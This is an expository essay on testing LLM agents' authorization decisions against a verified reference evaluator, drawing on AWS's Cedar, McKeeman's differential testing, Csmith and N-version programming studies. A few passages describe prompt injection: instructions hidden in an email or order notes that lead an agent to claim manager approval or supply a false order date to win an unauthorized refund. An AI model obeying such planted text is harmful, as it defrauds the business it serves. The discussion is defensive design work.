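# Testing LLM agents' authorization decisions against a small verified reference evaluator

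## Authorization decisions, test oracles and the places a language model can occupy

In computer security, an authorization decision allows or denies a party's request to perform an action on a resource in a particular context. Programs have long computed these decisions from written rules, called policies. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the party the principal and describes it as the unit of accountability in a computer system. That description fits less well when the party is a program controlled by a large language model (LLM), which can misread a rule or follow instructions from the wrong person.

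*Cedar* (2024) describes how engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) test the code that computes authorization decisions in Cedar, their open-source policy language. Cedar has a production implementation written in Rust and a model written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The engineers run both programs on the same randomly generated inputs and investigate every difference, a method called differential random testing. The Lean model serves as a reference evaluator, which is a small executable program, with proved properties, that computes the decision a policy implies for a request. An LLM agent's answers may change from one run to the next. Whether the same comparison can check its decisions depends on what the language model contributes to them and on whether a correct answer is available for comparison.

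### From a tool call to a decision

A language model on its own only produces text. An LLM agent combines a model with an ordinary program, the orchestrator, that acts on the text. The orchestrator gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies values for its parameters. The orchestrator runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one.

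The model can reach the outside world only through the orchestrator, so AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* places the security check at that boundary. (Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents.) The check needs an authorization request in a fixed form, which in Cedar has four parts: the principal who wants to act, the action, the resource it acts on, and the context, which records other circumstances such as the time.

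AWS's *Policy Overview* gives an example of translating a tool call into an authorization request. An agent calls a refund tool with order number 12345 and an amount of $450, and a login token identifies the user as user-123. The user becomes the principal, the tool's name becomes the action, and the gateway the call passes through becomes the resource. The order number and amount go into the context. Other systems divide requests in much the same way. In the general standard *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a request has a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context, and the reply is true or false. The standard also separates the component that makes the decision from the component that enforces it.

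Cedar's authorizer evaluates a request against all of its policies, each of which either permits or forbids. If the request satisfies any forbid policy, the authorizer denies it, even if it also satisfies permit policies (forbid overrides permit). If the request satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, the authorizer allows it. If it satisfies no policy, the authorizer denies it (default deny).

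These rules let people read policies one at a time. Only a permit policy can grant access, so nobody has to work out whether other policies allow a request by not mentioning it. A forbid policy still applies whatever permit policies somebody adds later, and the order of the policies makes no difference. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that AWS proved all of this for Cedar's authorizer. AWS illustrates a drawback of the rules with two refund policies. One permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and the other forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each looks reasonable on its own, but together they leave gold customers with no refunds.

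### A refund policy

Consider a customer-service agent for an online shop. It may refund up to $500, within 90 days of the order, only for the customer in the current session, and never on an account flagged for fraud. The limit applies to each refund separately. In the style of Cedar, with money in cents so that all amounts are whole numbers, the policy reads:

```
// Policy 1: refunds the agent may make
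permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amountCents <= 50000 &&
  context.now <= resource.placedAt.offset(duration("90d")) &&
  resource.customer == context.sessionCustomer
};

// Policy 2: never on a flagged account
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when { resource.customer.fraudFlag };
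```

The lines in round brackets are the scope, which fixes the principals, actions and resources that a policy covers. The `when` clause adds conditions, and `&&` means "and". Two requests, alike except for the customer's record, come out differently:

| | Allowed request | Denied request |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | the support agent | the support agent |
| Action | refund | refund |
| Resource | order 1001 | order 1002 |
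| Context | $120; 1 June; Ana's session | $120; 1 June; Ben's session |
| Shop's records | Ana ordered on 2 May; no fraud flag | Ben ordered on 2 May; fraud flag |
| Policy 1 (permit) | satisfied | satisfied |
| Policy 2 (forbid) | not satisfied | satisfied |
| Decision | allow | deny |

Ben's request meets every condition for a refund and is denied only because forbid overrides permit. If Ana's agent had asked for $620, the request would have matched neither policy, and the evaluator would have denied it by default.

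If a customer's record has no `fraudFlag` attribute, evaluating policy 2 produces an error. Cedar skips any policy that produces an error, so policy 1 alone decides, and the request is allowed. Cedar's documentation warns that a forbid policy may fail to block access in this way. The designers considered denying every request on which some policy produces an error, but decided against it because adding a single faulty policy could make an application refuse everybody. The authorizer reports the error with its decision, so an application can still choose to refuse the request. The policy's author can also use Cedar's `has` operator to check for the attribute first, and treat a missing flag as a raised one. The refund example assumes that every customer record has the flag.

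It also matters where each fact in a request comes from. Here the order date and the fraud flag come from the shop's records, the session customer comes from the login, and the amount comes from the model's tool call. A limit on the amount still works as long as the tool pays out the same number that the policy checked. A claim of authority is less safe to accept from the model. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email or the notes on an order, and the model may follow them because language models do not reliably distinguish commands from data. If the request had a field for a manager's approval and the model filled it in, one sentence in a customer's email might be enough to lift the limit.

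AWS makes the same distinction between facts from the login token, which the model cannot alter, and tool inputs, which the model supplies. But its example of a 90-day refund rule takes the order date from the tool inputs. If the model misreads the date or someone plants a false one, the model could obtain a refund that the shop's records would rule out.

### Test oracles and the oracle problem

It is easy to run a system that makes these decisions on ten thousand requests, but finding out which answers are wrong requires a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes the correct from the incorrect behaviours of the system under test, and they trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a correct answer to compare a result with.

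Some faults have a ready-made test oracle. A crash, for example, is a failure whatever the program's purpose. Authorization faults are rarely so easy to detect. If an agent refunds Ben's order without authorization, the refund runs without error and the log records it as successful.

Barr and colleagues define a test oracle *D* as a partial function from test runs to true or false, partial because it may have no verdict on some runs. They compare it with the ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that is always right. *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*) for every run *a*, meaning that every run it accepts is correct. It is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*) for every run *a*, meaning that it accepts every correct run.

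A reference evaluator supplies a simple oracle. For each request *r*, the oracle compares the decision of the system under test, *s*(*r*), with the evaluator's decision, *e*(*r*), and accepts the run exactly when the two are equal. Because there are only two possible decisions, the oracle's verdict is correct exactly when *e*(*r*) is correct. When *e*(*r*) is wrong, the oracle passes the wrong decision and reports the right one as a fault. Proofs about the evaluator establish that it applies a policy properly, but not that the shop wrote the policy it wanted.

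Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) is the classic treatment of the oracle problem. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Some such programs are written to find an answer that nobody knows, and others produce more output than anyone can check. Weyuker also described testers who misunderstand what a program should do and so check it against a different specification from the one its programmer had in mind.

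Refunds can run into all of these difficulties. A clerk with the two policies can settle Ana's request in a minute, but not a hundred thousand requests like it. Mistaken specifications are also easy to find. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement for a sample refund tool as "$500 or less", but its policy has the condition `amount < 500`. A tester who works from the English and a tester who works from the code will expect opposite answers for a refund of exactly $500. There are also cases where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 93 because the shop's own courier lost the parcel for a week. The policy denies the request by default, but perhaps nobody at the shop ever considered the case.

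Weyuker's main practical suggestion was the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to the same specification. When the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so the tester knows where to look without knowing the right answer in advance. A reference evaluator is a pseudo-oracle backed by proofs, so the tester has better grounds to suspect the other program first.

### Proposer, judge and author

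A language model can occupy three places in a system that makes authorization decisions, and each raises a different testing question. As a proposer, the model suggests an action for something else to judge. As a judge, it decides whether to allow or deny the action. As an author, it writes the policy or the evaluator's code. A single deployment may well have models in all three places, and good test results for one are weak evidence about the others.

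A model acting as a proposer makes no authorization decisions. When the support agent calls the refund tool, a gate (a deterministic component outside the model) evaluates the call against the policy and decides whether to allow it. The model can be badly wrong about the refund rules without any money leaving the shop improperly. Tests therefore need to check whether every tool call passes through the gate, whether the request describes what the tool will actually do, and whether the gate computes the right decision. How often the model proposes forbidden refunds measures its grasp of the rules, not the shop's security. That is still worth knowing, since an agent whose calls are often refused is a poor agent. An operator can count these proposals using the logging mode in AWS's policy engine, which records decisions without enforcing them.

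When the model acts as a judge, its answer is the authorization decision. The shop might put its refund rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, and give the agent a refund tool with no other check on it. Every refund the agent issues or declines is then an authorization decision. The shop might instead ask a second model to approve the first model's calls. AWS argues against relying on such controls, because prompt injection or a plain error can defeat a system prompt, and recommends a deterministic layer outside the agent. AWS sells such a layer, but its argument holds regardless, because the shop's rules and an attacker's text reach the model through the same channel.

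A model used as a judge has the same role as Cedar's Rust code in AWS's own tests, so the comparison with a reference evaluator carries over most directly to this case. The tester gives the judge and the evaluator the same request and checks whether their decisions match. The aim is to find out how often, and on what kinds of request, the model departs from the policy. This is harder to establish than it is for Rust code because the model may answer the same request differently at another time.

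When a language model writes the policy instead of deciding each request, its errors occur earlier, in the policy itself. AWS offers a service in which an administrator describes a rule in English and a language model drafts the Cedar policy. A validator then checks that the draft refers to real tools and parameters, and an analysis program turns each policy into a mathematical formula to look for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. In one of AWS's examples, a policy requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, where the writer meant "or". These checks don't compare the policy with what the administrator wanted, so a draft that allowed refunds up to $5,000 would pass even if the administrator wanted a lower limit.

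The oracle a tester can use depends on whether the model wrote evaluator code or a policy. A tester can run model-written evaluator code against the reference evaluator, just as AWS does with its Rust implementation. But agreement with the reference evaluator doesn't show that a model-written policy matches what the shop intended. Given the $5,000 draft, the reference evaluator and the production code will both allow a $4,000 refund, which the policy permits but the shop didn't intend. To catch that error, a tester needs a separate statement of the shop's intent, which often nobody has written down.

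## McKeeman's method: finding bugs by comparing programs on random inputs

Weyuker's pseudo-oracle requires a second program, which can take as much work to write as the first. Many groups have built C compilers, so a second one already exists. At Digital Equipment Corporation (DIGITAL), a computer manufacturer where William McKeeman worked, engineers generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers and compared what the compiled programs printed. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) presents this as a way to use computer time in place of human effort. Few random tests reveal differences between usable compilers, but a computer can run millions of tests, and people need to look only at those with different results.

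### From a random program to a bug report

A generator writes a C program and passes it to all the compilers, and each compiled version runs. An analysis program then keeps the test if DIGITAL's compiler crashed or never finished, if some of the runs ended abnormally and others didn't, or if all of them finished but their output differed. It discards everything else, including tests on which a comparison compiler crashed, because DIGITAL had no interest in reporting other companies' bugs.

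A generated program that exposes a bug is typically 500 to 600 lines of meaningless code, which is tedious to debug. The next step is therefore test-case reduction, which shrinks the program while preserving the failure. McKeeman's reducer had 23 transformations, such as removing a statement, changing a constant to 1 or deleting an `if` clause. It applied one, reran the test, and kept the change if the failure remained. Otherwise it undid the change and tried another. It stopped when a full cycle of transformations left the program unchanged. The result was usually a few lines long, and producing it often took more than 10,000 compilations.

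A single expression was enough to trigger some of the resulting bugs. Several compilers crashed on `1 ? 1 : 1/0`, which should give 1 because C never performs the division. Ten nested pairs of parentheses made one compiler report a false error, 100 pairs crashed it, and 10,000 crashed the server it ran on.

Reduction would work much the same way on authorization requests. If two evaluators disagreed about a refund under forty policies, a reducer could delete policies and attributes one at a time until perhaps only the amount limit and a refund of exactly $500 remained.

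### Seven levels of input

Random characters are easy to generate, but a compiler rejects them almost at once, so they test very little of it. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of input, each of which reaches further into the compiler:

| Level | Generated input | What it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | The lexer, which splits text into words and symbols. One compiler crashed on an overlong line. |
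| 2 | Valid words and symbols in random order | The rest of the lexer, and the parser's error handling. One compiler crashed on the number `1E1000`. |
| 3 | Syntactically correct programs | The rest of the parser, and messages about declarations. One parser rejected `1==1==1`, which is legal. |
| 4 | Type-correct programs | Much of the logic that works out what a program means. Some programs run, so their output can be compared. |
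| 5 | Programs that obey every rule a compiler can check in advance | Code generation, since most programs now compile and run. Many stop early because they divide by zero. |
| 6 | Programs that also break no rule while running | The same parts as level 5, but a difference in output is now evidence of a bug. |
| 7 | Random code inside a hand-written model program | The same parts again, in programs that print their variables and look more like real code. |

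McKeeman used a stochastic grammar for the middle levels, which is a set of rules for building programs with a probability attached to each rule. For example, one rule might end a sum after the current term, and another might add another term. If the generator adds a term with probability *q* each time, the average number of terms *L* satisfies *L* = 1 + *qL*, so *L* = 1/(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.9 the average sum has ten terms. When many rules refer to each other, badly chosen probabilities can produce programs that grow without end, and McKeeman solved a system of such equations to rule this out.

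Level 7 also let testers turn a failing program from the field into a model and generate many variations around it, instead of adding only that program to the test suite.

McKeeman also warned about forgotten inputs. A compiler's behaviour depends on its command-line options, and the first test with randomly chosen options revealed a compiler that could not compile its own header files. Policies and customer records are similarly easy to forget when testing a policy evaluator. A generator that varies only the refund requests leaves most of the evaluator's behaviour untested.

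### Programs with no single right answer

The C standard leaves some programs without a fixed meaning. If a program reads a variable before giving it a value, its behaviour is undefined, and the compiler may produce anything. In other cases the behaviour is unspecified, so the compiler may choose between several options, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. Two correct compilers can give different results for such a program, so a difference doesn't prove that either has a bug.

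McKeeman could not make the generator avoid all these programs without also excluding valid ones, so he checked for them afterwards. When a program produced a difference, the generator rewrote it with a function call in place of each arithmetic operator. For `a << b`, which shifts the bits of `a` by `b` places, the function checked that `b` was not negative and was smaller than the number of bits. If any check failed, the tester discarded the test.

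Reduction can bring the problem back. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, give a small example:

```
int main (void) {
  int x;
  x = 2;
  return x + 1;
}
```

The program should return 3. Suppose a faulty compiler makes it return something else, and the reducer tries deleting the line `x = 2;`. The compilers still disagree, so the reducer keeps the deletion. But the program now reads `x` before anything has set it, and even the standard compilers GCC and Clang return different results for it. The reducer has lost the original bug and will go on shrinking a program that is no longer evidence of a compiler bug. Compiler developers at best ignore bug reports based on such programs. Regehr and colleagues therefore built reducers that check for undefined behaviour such as this during reduction.

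### Why developers did not want the bugs

McKeeman admits that the method was unpopular with the people whose software it tested. Teams that already had a long list of customer complaints didn't welcome new bug reports from a machine every night. When a random program exposed a bug, a typical reply was "Nobody would do that." McKeeman thought the teams' objections had some basis, and quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had visited the group, as saying, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." Random testing also finds the same bug repeatedly until somebody fixes it.

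McKeeman concluded that the method suits software that already has few known errors, and that it is pointless unless the developers want better testing. The objection that nobody would send such an input is weaker for authorization, because an attacker can send odd requests that no ordinary customer would.

### Csmith

The best-known successor to McKeeman's generator is Csmith. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that three years of testing with Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

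Csmith's main advance was to avoid undefined and unspecified behaviour while it generates a program. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 of unspecified behaviour. Csmith rules out some of them by construction, for example by initialising every variable at its declaration. For others, it analyses each new fragment of code and drops it if it is unsafe. It also adds run-time checks, such as wrappers around arithmetic that might overflow. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables, so the tester has only one number to compare.

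The reception was again mixed. LLVM's developers often fixed bugs within hours, but no commercial vendor responded warmly. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the risk of bad publicity and to the fact that they weren't paying customers.

CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that covers most of its translation steps. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unproved front end, but even after about six years of processor time it found none of the optimizer bugs it had found in every other compiler it tested. AWS follows similar reasoning in using a proved model as the trusted side for Cedar.

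A generator may stop finding bugs because of its own limits. Csmith eventually stops finding bugs in a given compiler, but Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that other techniques later found many more in the same versions of GCC and LLVM. Csmith's programs were biased in a way that kept them from exercising parts of the compilers.

More recently, the method has been used to test code written by AI. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a 100,000-line compiler written by 16 AI agents. Regehr (2026) tested it with a newer generator, YARPGen, and gave each reduced failing program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that it could fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with YARPGen and as many with Csmith found no more cases where the compiler generated wrong code. Codex made a serious mistake only once, on a poorly reduced program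 that contained undefined behaviour.

### What agreement shows

A difference on a valid input doesn't show which program is wrong. McKeeman's testers found that most of the bugs they exposed were in the comparison compilers, not in DIGITAL's own. With three or more programs, a tester can side with the majority, though the majority can be wrong. A tester can also decide in advance which program to trust. Gulzar, Zhu and Han's *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* describes the method's use at Google, where engineers run the old and new versions of a system on the same data, assume the old version is right, and look for unexpected changes.

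Agreement is harder to interpret, because two programs agree when both are right and also when both give the same wrong answer. A defect that causes the second kind of agreement is called a common-mode fault, and comparing the programs cannot detect it.

How often this happens was an urgent question in the 1980s because of N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 already had two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. An operator could similarly run two policy engines side by side and refuse any request on which they differ. All such designs assume that separately written programs rarely fail together.

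In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the 241 values each program produced per input with those of a carefully tested reference program.

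Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. To find out whether they failed independently, Knight and Leveson worked out how often they should coincide by chance. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the probability that none fails on a given test is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

Let *P*₁ be the probability that exactly one fails. Two or more then fail with probability 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. For the failure rates in the experiment, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million tests. The experiment found 1,255, roughly 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

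Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged through earlier use. They pointed out that they had studied only one application, and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile, though less reliable than the theory predicted.

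The result holds for programs written by AI too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents the same specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs had the same geometric error, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the worst trios failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't correct an error that at least two of the three programs share.

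Yang and colleagues, by contrast, never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs are in optimizers, whose internal designs differ greatly. It probably also helps that Csmith generates only programs with a single clear meaning, which avoids many of the places where two people might misread the standard. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed any error common to all the compilers. An authorization evaluator seems closer to the missile program than to an optimizer, because much of its difficulty lies in conditions and boundary cases that people can misread in the same way.

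An authorization decision also has only two possible answers, so if two evaluators both get a refund request wrong, they give the same answer and a comparison misses the error. Two missile programs could both fail on an input and still produce different outputs, which a comparison would catch.

Comparison can still find faults when programs share some failures. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a model, developed with Susan Brilliant, of how many extra tests this takes. Suppose a fault makes a program fail on a random test with probability *p*, and on a fraction *r* of those failures the other program gives the same wrong answer. A tester who knew all the right answers would need 1/*p* tests on average to find the fault, while one who can only compare the two programs needs at most 1/((1 − *r*)*p*) on average. That is up to twice as many tests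 when *r* is 0.5, and up to fifty times as many when *r* is 0.98. When *r* is 1, comparison may never find the fault.

For example, suppose every order in the shop leaves the warehouse three days after the customer places it and arrives seven days after. The 90-day limit should run from the order date, but program A counts from delivery and program B from dispatch. A then allows refunds on days 91 to 97 that it should deny, and B does so on days 91 to 93. The programs differ only on days 94 to 97, so if the test requests are spread evenly over the days, *r* for A's fault is 3/7 and finding it takes 1.75 times as many tests as it would if B were correct. Fixing A exposes B's fault too. If both programs had counted from delivery, comparing them would never have revealed the mistake.

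### What the method assumes

Comparing programs on random inputs works only if the outputs are comparable, the runs are repeatable, the inputs are valid, and the programs' errors are at least partly independent.

Making programs' outputs comparable can take some work. Compilers word their error messages differently, and McKeeman printed only a few digits of each decimal number so that rounding differences would not look like bugs. Google's engineers complained of noisy differences that a person had to sort through. Comparing only allow or deny decisions avoids these problems, but comparing the reasons an evaluator gives for them may not.

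Repeatability matters because a program that gives different answers to the same input can differ from its reference by chance. Yang and colleagues explicitly require deterministic implementations. Reduction depends on repeatability even more, since each of its thousands of steps checks whether the failure still occurs, and an inconsistent result can lead to a wrong choice about what to remove.

An input is valid here if the specification gives it exactly one right answer. The shop's English rule, "within 90 days of the order", leaves unclear whether the last day ends at midnight or at the hour of purchase. Two careful programmers could choose differently, and their programs would then disagree because the rule is ambiguous, not because either program has a bug. The Cedar policy removes the ambiguity by adding 90 days to the time of the order.

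Independence is the hardest condition to check, because the results don't show when it fails. Google's tests mostly lack it, since a fault in the old version is usually in the new one too. That is acceptable when the aim is to see what a change has altered, but it is a more serious problem for a tester who plans to have language models write both the evaluator and its reference. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and measured how much majority voting improved reliability. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

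## How Cedar checks production code against a proved model

Voting among similar programs does not protect an operator from mistakes the programs share. Cedar's developers at AWS compare only two programs, written for different purposes. The Lean model is short so that people can read it and prove theorems about it. The Rust code that customers run has to be fast and produce useful error messages. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) calls this arrangement verification-guided development.

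For each core component, Cedar's engineers prove properties of a Lean model and compare the model with the Rust production code every day. A fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, produces random policies, data and requests for the comparison. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, the engineers release a new version of Cedar only when its model, proofs and comparison tests are up to date.

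Three components have Lean models. The evaluator works out the value of an expression such as `context.amountCents <= 50000`. The authorizer runs the evaluator on each policy and combines the results into an allow or a deny. Before a policy is used, the validator checks it against a schema that describes the application's data. The shop's schema would record that every order has a customer and every customer has a fraud flag, so a policy that misspelled `fraudFlag` would fail validation.

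### The model and its proofs

In simplified form, the Lean authorizer looks like this:

```
def isAuthorized (request) (entities) (policies) :=
  let forbids := satisfied forbid policies
  let permits := satisfied permit policies
  if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty
  then allow
  else deny
```

The real function also reports which policies determined the decision. In Cedar, entities are principals, actions and resources, together with the data attached to them.

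The theorem that forbid overrides permit covers every request *r*, every collection of entities *E* and every set of policies *P*. If *P* contains a forbid policy that *r* satisfies given *E*, then isAuthorized(*r*, *E*, *P*) = deny. Disselkoen and colleagues prove this by assuming that such a policy exists, replacing `isAuthorized` with its definition, and applying an earlier result that the list `forbids` can't then be empty. The condition after `if` is therefore false, so the result must be deny. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks finished proofs, confirms this for infinitely many combinations of policies.

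The engineers proved seven properties in all:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Forbid overrides permit | If a request satisfies any forbid policy, the decision is deny. |
| Default deny | If a request satisfies no permit policy, the decision is deny. |
| Explicit allow | If the decision is allow, the request satisfied some permit policy. |
| Order independence | Reordering or duplicating policies doesn't change the decision. |
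| Sound slicing | To save time, Cedar can evaluate only the policies relevant to a request. The decision is the same as with the full set. |
| Validation soundness | If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never produces a type error. |
| Termination | Cedar's functions always finish. |

The properties that concern decisions guard against false allows. Explicit allow is equivalent to default deny, since there are only two possible decisions. All seven properties would still hold if the authorizer denied every request. Somebody therefore has to read the definition to check that Cedar grants the refunds it should, which is one reason to keep the definition short.

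The Lean model has 1,673 lines, the proofs have 5,714, and the production Rust code has 15,693, not counting 20,458 lines of tests. The model is about a tenth of the size of the production code, which is how AWS often describes it. The production code includes a 4,114-line parser, which turns the text of a policy into a data structure and has no Lean model. The model is about a seventh of the size of the remaining production code.

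More than four fifths of the proof lines concern the validator, whose soundness proof took 18 person-days, according to AWS. The evaluator and authorizer together have 897 lines of model and only 347 of proof, so most of the evaluator's behavior is defined in the model but not covered by a proof. If the Lean evaluator treated `<=` as `<`, it would deny a refund of exactly $500, and all seven theorems would still hold. In their documentation, Cedar's developers call the model their "definition of the ground truth", and for expressions like this one there is nothing else to check it against.

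Cedar's engineers found four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it finishes, and while writing one, the engineers discovered that the validator could run forever on some inputs. They found the other three bugs while proving soundness. The team had written its first model in Dafny, another language for verified software. In a 2023 proposal, it argued for moving to Lean because Lean was better suited to long proofs of this kind.

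### Two alternatives AWS rejected

AWS could have avoided the random comparison by writing a fast, full-featured Cedar in Lean, proving it equivalent to the model and shipping the C code that Lean's compiler generates. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against this because few programmers know Lean and the language lacks many of the libraries available in mainstream languages. Anyone debugging a failure might also have to trace the generated C back to its Lean source. C doesn't prevent memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole.

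*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a related bug, found in 2026 by fuzzing a verified Lean version of the zlib compression library. The bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. Lean's release notes (2026) record a fix on 14 April. Cedar runs Lean code only during testing, so a fault like this might spoil a test but wouldn't expose a customer's system.

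AWS does ship Lean code in one of its privacy products. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes this verified component, for which the engineers built their own translator so they didn't have to rely on Lean's compiler.

The other alternative was to prove the Rust code correct directly. In 2024, the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library, supported only some styles of code and sometimes failed on large programs. Disselkoen and colleagues expected that engineers would have to rewrite their code in awkward ways at each release to keep the proofs working.

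This objection is weaker now that Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, have verified 16,700 lines of Rust in and around SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, slightly more than Cedar's production code had in 2024. Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, AI agents write most of the proofs, and Lean checks them. The Lean code totals 237,000 lines. Aeneas still doesn't support concurrency or several other features of Rust, and nobody has proved that its translation is correct. Cryptographic code consists largely of arithmetic on arrays, whereas a policy evaluator processes nested expressions, strings and sets, which may be harder to translate.

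AWS's tool Kani turns Rust code and a claim about it into a logical formula, then uses a solver to search for an input that violates the claim. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) report in *Kani* that the tool runs on every code change in several production projects and has found eleven bugs that testing and fuzzing missed.

One of their examples, a function of about ten lines that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers, also shows how quickly such claims become difficult to prove. A direct check with Kani that the result divides both inputs hadn't finished after an hour. With extra annotations from the programmer, Kani finished in 0.54 seconds but proved only that the result is greater than zero, because the solver couldn't handle the full claim. Proving that an evaluator interprets every policy correctly would be a far larger task.

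Verifying the Rust code directly would still require a model, because the proof has to compare the code with some statement of what Cedar should do. Ho and colleagues wrote such statements from published cryptographic standards and tested them against official examples to catch any misreadings.

Another approach is to generate the production code from the specification. Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, present this as an improvement on Cedar, which relies on testing to link its production code to the model. They pack a request and the policy into a 75-byte block and use a verified parser generator to produce C code that accepts the block exactly when the policy allows the request. One proof covers every policy in their language, so changing a rule doesn't require a new proof. However, their language is much narrower than Cedar's. A policy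 in their implementation has at most eight rules, each of which checks a path, a method, a minimum role and a set of capabilities. Such rules could not express the shop's refund policy, which compares an amount with a limit, a date with a deadline and one customer with another.

### Generating policies that test something

A Cedar decision depends on policies, entities and a request. A generator that produced each independently might combine the shop's fraud policy, which reads `resource.customer.fraudFlag`, with entities that are all photos and albums, and a request about an order that doesn't exist. Both programs would get an error when evaluating the policy, skip the policy, and deny the request by default. The test would pass without exercising much except error handling.

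Cedar's main generator first creates a schema, then entities that fit the schema, and then policies and requests that refer to those entities with mostly correct types. These inputs correspond roughly to McKeeman's level of type-correct programs.

Well-typed policies don't exercise the code that handles type errors, so the engineers added a generator that still takes its names from the schema but can produce ill-typed conditions, such as one that tests whether an order is less than 5. They first hoped this generator would be enough on its own, because their fuzzer, cargo-fuzz, favours inputs that reach code no earlier input has run, and they expected this to move it towards well-typed conditions. In practice, the generator that followed the types produced more complicated expressions, reached more of the core logic and found bugs sooner, so they kept both.

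Even when the generated policies ran every line of the code, many inputs exercised only error handling. The engineers also found that 35.5% of the conditions from the type-directed generator were just `true` or `false`, so those policies didn't test how Cedar compares numbers or searches a set. They then wrote a generator that produces expressions of every type, including numbers and strings. Only 9.7% of its true-or-false expressions were bare literals, and many of the others contained string literals, which helped test the error-prone code that interprets special characters in strings. The 9.7% isn't quite comparable with the 35.5%, which counted only whole policy conditions.

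Well-typed test inputs can still have values that don't expose a bug. If the Rust evaluator treated `<=` as `<`, it would differ from the model only when the two numbers in a comparison were equal. Cedar's integers have 64 bits, so a generator that drew both numbers uniformly at random would make them equal about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tests, or once in 500 million years at a hundred million tests a night. Line coverage wouldn't reveal the problem, because every test would run the faulty comparison. A generator that often reuses the same few numbers would find the bug almost immediately.

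### The 21 bugs found by testing

Some parts of Cedar have no Lean model to compare with. For these the engineers use property-based testing, which runs the Rust code on random inputs and checks that a general rule holds. For example, if Cedar prints a policy as text and parses the text again, it should get the same policy back. Together the two kinds of test found 21 bugs:

| What the test checks | Kind of test | Bugs |
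|---|---|---|
| The Rust and Lean authorizers agree | Comparison | 6 |
| The Rust and Lean validators agree | Comparison | 4 |
| Printing and parsing a policy returns the same policy | Property | 6 |
| Formatting a policy's text loses nothing | Property | 2 |
| Policies that pass validation cause no type errors | Property | 3 |
| The parser survives random bytes | Property | 0 |

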